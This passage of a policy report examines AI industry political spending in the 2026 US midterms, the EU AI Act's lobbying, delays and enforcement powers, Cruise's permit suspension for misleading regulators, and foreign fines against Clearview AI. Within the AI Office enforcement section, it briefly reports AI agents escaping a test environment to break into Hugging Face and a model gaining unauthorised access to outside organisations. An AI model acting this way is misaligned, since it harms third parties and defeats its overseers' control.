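Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they did not give the second half. OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman called it a personal donation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a statement on political advocacy, saying that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The decision became public only at the end of September. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff.

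Some OpenAI employees also promised the Guardrails Alliance a total of over $200,000 in July. The donation that Brockman withheld was over 100 times larger, so the employees had far more effect by objecting to his politics than they could have had by donating. Few other critics of a super PAC have such influence over one of its main donors.

Hashim and Irwin write that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped to found Leading the Future, so the company's distance from the group is less clear than its statement suggests. Lehane has since argued for mandatory federal safety requirements. Leading the Future also wants a national standard, but a light one.

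In October 2026 Jay Carney, who works for Conway, told Politico that Conway, a prominent Democratic donor, also regretted ever giving money to Leading the Future, as Hashim and Irwin report. Conway had already cut ties with Fairshake in 2024 after Fairshake said it would support the Republican running against Brown (Gerut, 2024, *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*). Losing a $500,000 donor hardly affects Leading the Future's budget, but it weakens the group's claim to be bipartisan. The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and the only candidate it spent significant sums to oppose was a Democrat. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

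### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

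Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost. But Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, so many of those candidates might have lost regardless of who supported them. The industry also faced opposition to data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that this opposition helped shape key races. But voters who are angry about a local data centre may have no view on whether federal law should override SB 53.

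Super PACs can report high win rates by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. A spokesman for Fairshake said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. This time Brown won a Senate seat even though Fairshake and other crypto committees spent $64 million to prevent it.

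White also found that candidates backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. Most of that money came from the crypto industry, so the result is weak evidence about AI spending alone. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How the money could affect AI laws

The Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The main goal of the super PAC Leading the Future was for Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress had not overridden any by December 2026. A super PAC can still influence legislators without winning elections.

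Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect Leading the Future to attack them and Public First to help them. The threat works if a legislator wants to avoid $8 million of attack advertisements, even if they don't believe that this amount defeated Bores.

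How seriously a legislator should take that threat depends on its likelihood and severity, as with the penalties in Becker's formula. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, almost all of it against Bores. Other supporters of AI rules could reasonably conclude that they were unlikely to be targeted next, and that if they were, rival donors might outspend the attackers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a seat in the state senate. But deterrence is hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly abandons a bill, or never writes one, leaves little evidence of the reason.

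Supporting candidates who are sure to win may earn goodwill with people who will write the laws, but it can't change who sits in Congress and doesn't guarantee their agreement. In the autumn, for example, Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Goodwill is likely to matter most where voters are not paying attention. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue. NBC News found in March 2026 that 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A member of Congress who openly opposed all AI regulation might therefore lose votes. Few voters would notice if the same member agreed to a weaker audit requirement or a broader preemption clause, and those details can be worth a great deal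 to a developer.

Hashim expects Leading the Future to regroup with a much more partisan plan for 2028. Before then, it has to seek preemption of state AI laws from a Democratic-controlled Congress, having spent 28 per cent of its election money on supporting Democrats.

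## The European Union's AI Act: lobbying, delay and powers of enforcement

While Congress debated whether to override state laws, the European Union already had a binding law on general-purpose AI models. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers any company that offers a model in the EU, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as European developers such as Mistral in France. Companies and their investors first tried to keep general-purpose models out of the Act. They later objected to the code of practice on how to comply with it, and campaigned to delay the Act.

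### Duties on developers of general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This threshold is a thousandth of the one in California's SB 53, so the Act covers many more developers.

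*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists four main duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. A developer has to document how it trained and tested a model, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It has to tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and can't do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of data mining. It also has to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Developers that release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

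The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The legal definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread at scale. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

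The Act's duty to mitigate risks is stricter than SB 53's duty for developers to follow a framework they write themselves. However, the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

### The fight over general-purpose models, 2022 to 2023

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI mostly by its use. Software for screening job applicants would count as "high-risk" and have to meet strict requirements, but the draft had no specific rules for models that could screen applicants, write poems and do many other tasks. In 2022 EU governments discussed applying the high-risk requirements to such models too.

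OpenAI opposed this in a white paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Time magazine later obtained the paper through a freedom of information request. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on companies that put a model to a risky use. That division is reasonable where the danger depends on the use, since a developer can't foresee every customer's plans, but customers usually can't inspect the training data or repair a defect in the model.

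In June 2023 the European Parliament gave these models separate, lighter duties. OpenAI had avoided the high-risk category, though we can't tell from its white paper how much that document contributed to the result.

European companies then campaigned against even the lighter duties. More than 150 executives signed an open letter that month warning that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. The letter's organisers included Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture firm La Famiglia had invested in Mistral, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying models. Andreessen Horowitz led a large investment in Mistral at the end of the year and later used a similar argument against SB 1047.

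In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Negotiators rejected that proposal in December but reserved the heaviest duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold few European models were then likely to reach. Two months later Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, and some members of the Parliament complained that a campaign to protect a European company had also benefited Microsoft.

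Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, used the EU's published records to count 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them. It and the German group LobbyControl later calculated from the EU's lobbying register that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers all digital policy, and companies declare their own spending. The figures are good evidence that industry had far more access than its critics, but they don't show which clauses industry changed.

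### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but leaves the method to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models are expected to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

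Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had attended special workshops with the experts, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. Some of this access was sensible because developers know which tests are feasible, but it also gave them an advantage in weakening a code that the Commission would use to judge them.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI and expose trade secrets. OpenAI soon asked California to treat the code's signatories as compliant with state law.

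Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Both companies are still bound by the Act, and a developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in developers that sign the code, while other developers can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These advantages make the code less voluntary than it looks and give a company reason to sign even if it dislikes some of the contents.

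### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, a month before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on those rules and the rules on high-risk uses. The companies included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They wrote through the EU AI Champions Initiative. General Catalyst, an American venture firm that had invested in Mistral, had launched the initiative.

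A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause. But on 19 November the Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the high-risk rules (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, gives the official reason for the delay. The technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. This justifies some delay, since a company can't design a product to a standard that doesn't exist. The lobbying may still have affected its length and what else changed.

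Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators missed their late-April target because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws. The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
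| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
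| Ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The campaign therefore won a long delay to the duties on companies that make or use high-risk systems, but not to the duties on general-purpose models. Manufacturers also benefited when legislators removed machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Legislators weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now have to support staff training but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

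The Omnibus strengthened the regulator that frontier developers face. The final text on EUR-Lex gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, officials can inspect a company's EU offices, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

### The burden on European firms

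The companies that asked for a pause argued that the Act would leave Europe behind in AI. An American developer can postpone a product in Europe until the product complies, and still earn money at home. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld some models from the EU. A European start-up usually sells at home first, so it must pay for lawyers and documentation before it has much revenue. The burden also falls on European banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI, even if they never train a model. The Omnibus partly reflects this argument by extending relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, because they face similar administrative costs.

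Supporters of the Act can reply that legislators had already reduced its requirements. Most developers of general-purpose models only have to document their models, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Those that release their weights under a free licence, as Mistral often does, can skip much of the documentation. Small companies that make high-risk systems can file simplified documents. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

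The complaint about European firms is therefore much stronger against the high-risk rules than against the rules for models. A small company would have struggled to meet the high-risk requirements without standards, while the most expensive duties on models apply mainly to companies that can afford very large training runs. The main exception is a European developer that crosses the 10^25 threshold, because the threshold does not depend on revenue and crossing it removes the exemption for free licences.

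### How the Commission can enforce the rules on models

The AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models directly. Christoph contrasts this with EU privacy law, where 27 national authorities share the work and some lack staff.

An investigation normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The AI Office can ask for the documentation a developer is required to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

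If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the office access to the model, including its source code. Under the procedural rules adopted in July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging, so that it can't see what the evaluators test. Unlike the evaluators in the American FRONTIER Act, the appointed experts work for the regulator, not the developer.

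Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. In an urgent case, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

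These powers are broad. Article 93 allows a recall where it is "necessary and appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion and developers a reason to object. But a developer can challenge a recall in the EU's courts.

### A fine for Google

Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. *Article 99* sets a maximum of 7 per cent or €35 million for AI practices that the Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation.

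Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. A fine in 2026 for breaking the rules on models could therefore reach about $12.1 billion, and one for a banned practice about $28.2 billion. Even a 10 per cent chance of the smaller fine has an expected cost of $1.2 billion, far above SB 53's maximum penalty per violation.

An actual fine would probably be much smaller. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

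The €15 million figure affects only developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it raises the maximum fine from 3 to 30 per cent of turnover. The Act limits its other fines on small companies to the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is lower, but Article 101 has no such exception.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). This exception should matter less over time because developers often replace their leading models.

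Soares reported that the office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission wanted 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the office but specifies no sum. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

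On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, regarded the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. Some questions concerned safety. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) explains that others covered copyright and transparency, especially for companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published training summaries.

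The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office found the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

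Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to mitigate risks that come from "development". If the exemption covers these incidents, the Act will have the same gap as any law that applies only from public release.

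On 11 September Regnier told reporters that developers should get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had not announced a recall, a fine or formal proceedings against any developer under the rules for general-purpose models. It is investigating xAI's chatbot Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

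Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, especially since the office must gather evidence before it can fine anyone. But researchers and advocacy groups had written to the Commission urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the office to concentrate its few staff on the developers of the most capable models.

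The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. This gives the Commission a reason to be cautious, although there is no direct evidence that it has held back an AI case.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines under the AI Act will take time. The duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. It imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. At the same pace, the first fine for a developer of a general-purpose model would come in late 2028.

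## Cruise's driverless cars: what happens when a regulator can suspend a permit

California took Cruise's driverless taxis off its roads in 22 days, while a fine under the EU's AI Act may take years. Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors, needed permission from two state agencies to carry passengers without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services.

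### The crash and the briefings

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the suspension order from California DMV (2023). She was seriously injured, and Cruise later paid her $8 million in a settlement, as SFist (2024) reported.

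Consultants hired by Cruise traced the dragging to the car's software. The software had tracked the woman correctly before the collision but then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

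The DMV gave a different account. It said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full recording on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV, according to the report Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The law firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials.

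A Cruise employee told the California Public Utilities Commission by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission asked for video on 5 October and got the full version two weeks later, though Cruise's staff said the commission had turned down an earlier offer to see it. Cruise still claimed in a blog post on 24 October that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called that claim misleading.

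The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, did get the full video the day after the crash. But Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to the agency and did not correct them until 3 November.

### The suspension and the end of the service

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. Under the commission's rules, it automatically removed Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

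The DMV's order applied only in California, but Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars across the country, and later its supervised and manual driving. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications left. According to Cruise, nine others left in December, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams. The company also laid off about a quarter of its staff.

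Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix in April 2024 with a small fleet driven by people. On 10 December General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and merge Cruise's engineers with its own. The combined team would work mainly on driver assistance for private cars, which doesn't need a driverless permit as long as a person supervises it.

### Penalties for misleading regulators

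Three authorities penalised Cruise for what it had left out of its reports and briefings.

| Authority | Date | Sum | Legal basis | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | State law on passenger carriers: up to $7,500 per violation, applied to each of 15 days | Extra collision reports |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Federal vehicle safety law and a standing order to report crashes | Two years of extra reports and meetings, which NHTSA could extend by a year |
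| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | Federal criminal law against false records intended to influence an investigation | Three-year deferred prosecution, a safety compliance programme and annual reports |

Cruise first offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In the commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), the judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500. At the hearing, Cruise's president immediately raised the offer to that amount "in order to put this matter behind us", Local News Matters reported. The commission had also cited a statute that allows penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, or $1.5 million over 15 days, although the statute applies only where the law provides no other penalty.

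The federal reporting rule was stricter than the AI incident laws in California and New York. Cruise had to report a crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, its cars' traffic violations and the metrics it used to judge the cars' safety.

The criminal case concerned the first written report to NHTSA. It was a deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree not to pursue it if the company keeps to certain terms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Ten months earlier, in a review for Cruise, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish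 any intent to mislead regulators. The difference is a reason to be cautious about reviews that companies arrange of their own conduct. SFist reported that the commission had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

General Motors had paid far more for its own failures to inform NHTSA. In 2014 it paid $35 million for reporting too late a defect that could disable airbags, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*. A year later it forfeited $900 million in a criminal case over a deadly defect. Cruise's conduct was less serious, since NHTSA had the full video within a day. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation and ensuring that the employees it held responsible had left.

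### What the suspension cost

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, so the penalties equalled about seven hours of losses at that rate. A company that weighed only these penalties would have had little financial reason to be candid.

The suspension was far more expensive than the penalties. In its annual report for 2023, General Motors recorded $500 million in restructuring charges connected with the halt and Cruise's new strategy, about 240 times the total penalties. Little of the cost came from lost fares, because Cruise's total revenue was only $102 million that year. Its losses even fell by $1 billion in 2024 because it cut development spending. The main harm was that Cruise lost time while competitors continued to improve and expand.

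However, the suspension may not have caused the closure. In *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), and the business was losing $1.9 billion a year before the crash. General Motors also recorded charges of $600 million for shelving a purpose-built robotaxi and $500 million for the final restructuring. These costs did not all result from misleading a regulator, but losing permission to operate in its home city made funding Cruise harder to justify.

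### Why the DMV could act quickly

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after it received the full video. The commission penalized Cruise more than eight months after the crash, NHTSA did so after almost a year, and Cruise reached the criminal settlement after 13 months.

Because Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate, the agency did not have to sue or persuade a judge to grant an injunction. The police could impound any car that Cruise kept running under a suspended permit.

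The DMV also did not have to prove that every Cruise car was dangerous. It wrote only that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. Cruise then had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problem. Delay therefore hurt Cruise instead of leaving the public at risk, as it would have during a lawsuit.

Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not have paused the suspension. The DMV's director or the director's representative would have conducted the hearing, so the agency would have reviewed its own decision.

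### Tesla's driver-assistance system

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to supervise them, so California's driverless permit rules do not apply. Federal law lets carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, so Tesla could sell both systems without asking NHTSA first.

NHTSA instead has to find a defect after the cars are on the road. It opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings, and owners could keep using Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. Tesla had also recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 over how Full Self-Driving behaved at intersections.

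Victims can sue, but that takes longer still. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. The award is about 115 times Cruise's three penalties combined, but it doesn't oblige Tesla to change or withdraw Autopilot.

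The DMV also took action against Tesla in 2022, accusing it of using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing to suggest that its cars could drive themselves. In 2025 a judge found against Tesla and recommended a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV accepted the finding that December but gave Tesla time to comply. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV said that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

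The agency that stopped Cruise in 22 days thus took more than three years to change Tesla's advertising. It could threaten the company's licence in both cases, but the rules for driverless cars allowed it to suspend first and hold a hearing later, whereas it had to prove deception by Tesla before it could impose anything. The threat of losing the right to sell cars in California still led Tesla to make a change that the *Benavides* verdict did not require.

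### Safety and competition

Supporters of driverless cars can object that a suspension may do more harm than the crash that led to it. A human driver caused the first collision and fled, and nobody proposed taking all human drivers off the road. Cruise argued that, over time, driverless cars could greatly reduce the collisions that kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States. If its cars were already safer than human drivers, replacing them with ordinary taxis would have made the streets more dangerous. The DMV's order did not compare crash rates.

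Unlike one person's mistake, a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet. Every Cruise car might have dragged a pedestrian in the same circumstances, so a single crash was evidence about all of them. The DMV also needed honest reports from Cruise to judge whether the cars were safer. It did not suspend all driverless cars, and Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept operating. The DMV could have considered a narrower restriction, such as a smaller fleet. It had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

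Permits can also protect established companies from new ones, as in Stigler's theory of regulation. An open-ended suspension could bankrupt a start-up with a year's cash. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reported that General Motors left the robotaxi business just as Waymo was expanding to more cities. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reported that this left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis. There is no evidence that a competitor influenced the suspension, but Waymo had fewer competitors after General Motors left. A regulator could reduce the risk of protecting established companies by stating in advance what a suspended company must show, and by setting itself a deadline for deciding.

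### What general-purpose AI lacks

American AI developers don't hold a permit that a regulator could suspend. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a model only after identifying an imminent catastrophic risk. A permit system would instead require the developer to show that its model was safe enough to release.

Road regulators can also find out about accidents more easily. A crash happens in public, the police usually attend, and a car that drags someone leaves physical evidence. The DMV learned what Cruise had left out because another agency knew about it. When an AI agent misbehaves on a company's own servers, the only record may be the company's logs.

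Regulators can measure the safety of driverless cars in crashes per million miles and compare it with that of human drivers. General-purpose AI models have no equivalent measure. Ten million harmless conversations are little evidence of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so neither the developer nor the regulator can easily show when a suspension should end.

Suspending an AI model would also affect many more people than suspending Cruise's permit did. Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, but a hospital or software company that has built its systems on one model may not be able to replace it quickly. A regulator could limit the damage by suspending only the dangerous function, such as an agent's ability to act on outside computers, if the developer could separate it from the rest of the model.

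## Reaching companies abroad: Clearview AI and Grok

California could stop Cruise because Cruise's cars were on Californian roads. Regulators have far less power over a company that harms people in their country from an office abroad. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face recognition to police forces, received roughly €100 million in European fines and was still refusing to pay them in late 2025. But xAI, the American company that makes the chatbot Grok, has millions of users abroad, and in January 2026 it began restricting Grok's image tools within days of hearing from a foreign regulator.

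### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview's software searches the public web for pictures of faces. It stores each picture with its web address and converts the face into a numerical code. A police officer can upload a photo of an unknown person and get back matching pictures, with links to pages that often name the person. By 2024 the database held more than 30 billion photos, according to Hunton's *Dutch regulator fines Clearview AI 30.5 million euros*.

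The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and treats biometric codes as especially sensitive. Clearview had not asked the people in its database for consent. Regulators in five countries fined it, including the UK, which applied its own version of the GDPR.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Paid by October 2025? |
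|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | No; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order | No |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continuing | No |

Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection* puts Clearview's total fines at roughly €100 million, about half the company's value in early 2024. Outside the UK, Clearview had neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider.

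France had also told Clearview to delete the data of people in France, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, replied that nobody could tell from a web photo whether a person was French. That is true of many photos, but Clearview has this problem only because it collects every face it finds.

A regulator can seize money from a local bank account, but Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. To collect in New York, the regulator would need help from an American court, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, with good reason. If they routinely collected Dutch privacy fines, they would need a principled basis for refusing to collect penalties like those Russian courts imposed on Google for blocking state broadcasters on YouTube. By late 2024, those penalties had compounded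 to a 37-digit number of roubles.

The chance that Clearview will have to pay a fine in Europe is close to zero, so by Becker's formula a fine ten times larger would have deterred it little more. Clearview is much like a judgment-proof company, except that its assets are out of reach rather than too small.

### Whether European law applies to Clearview

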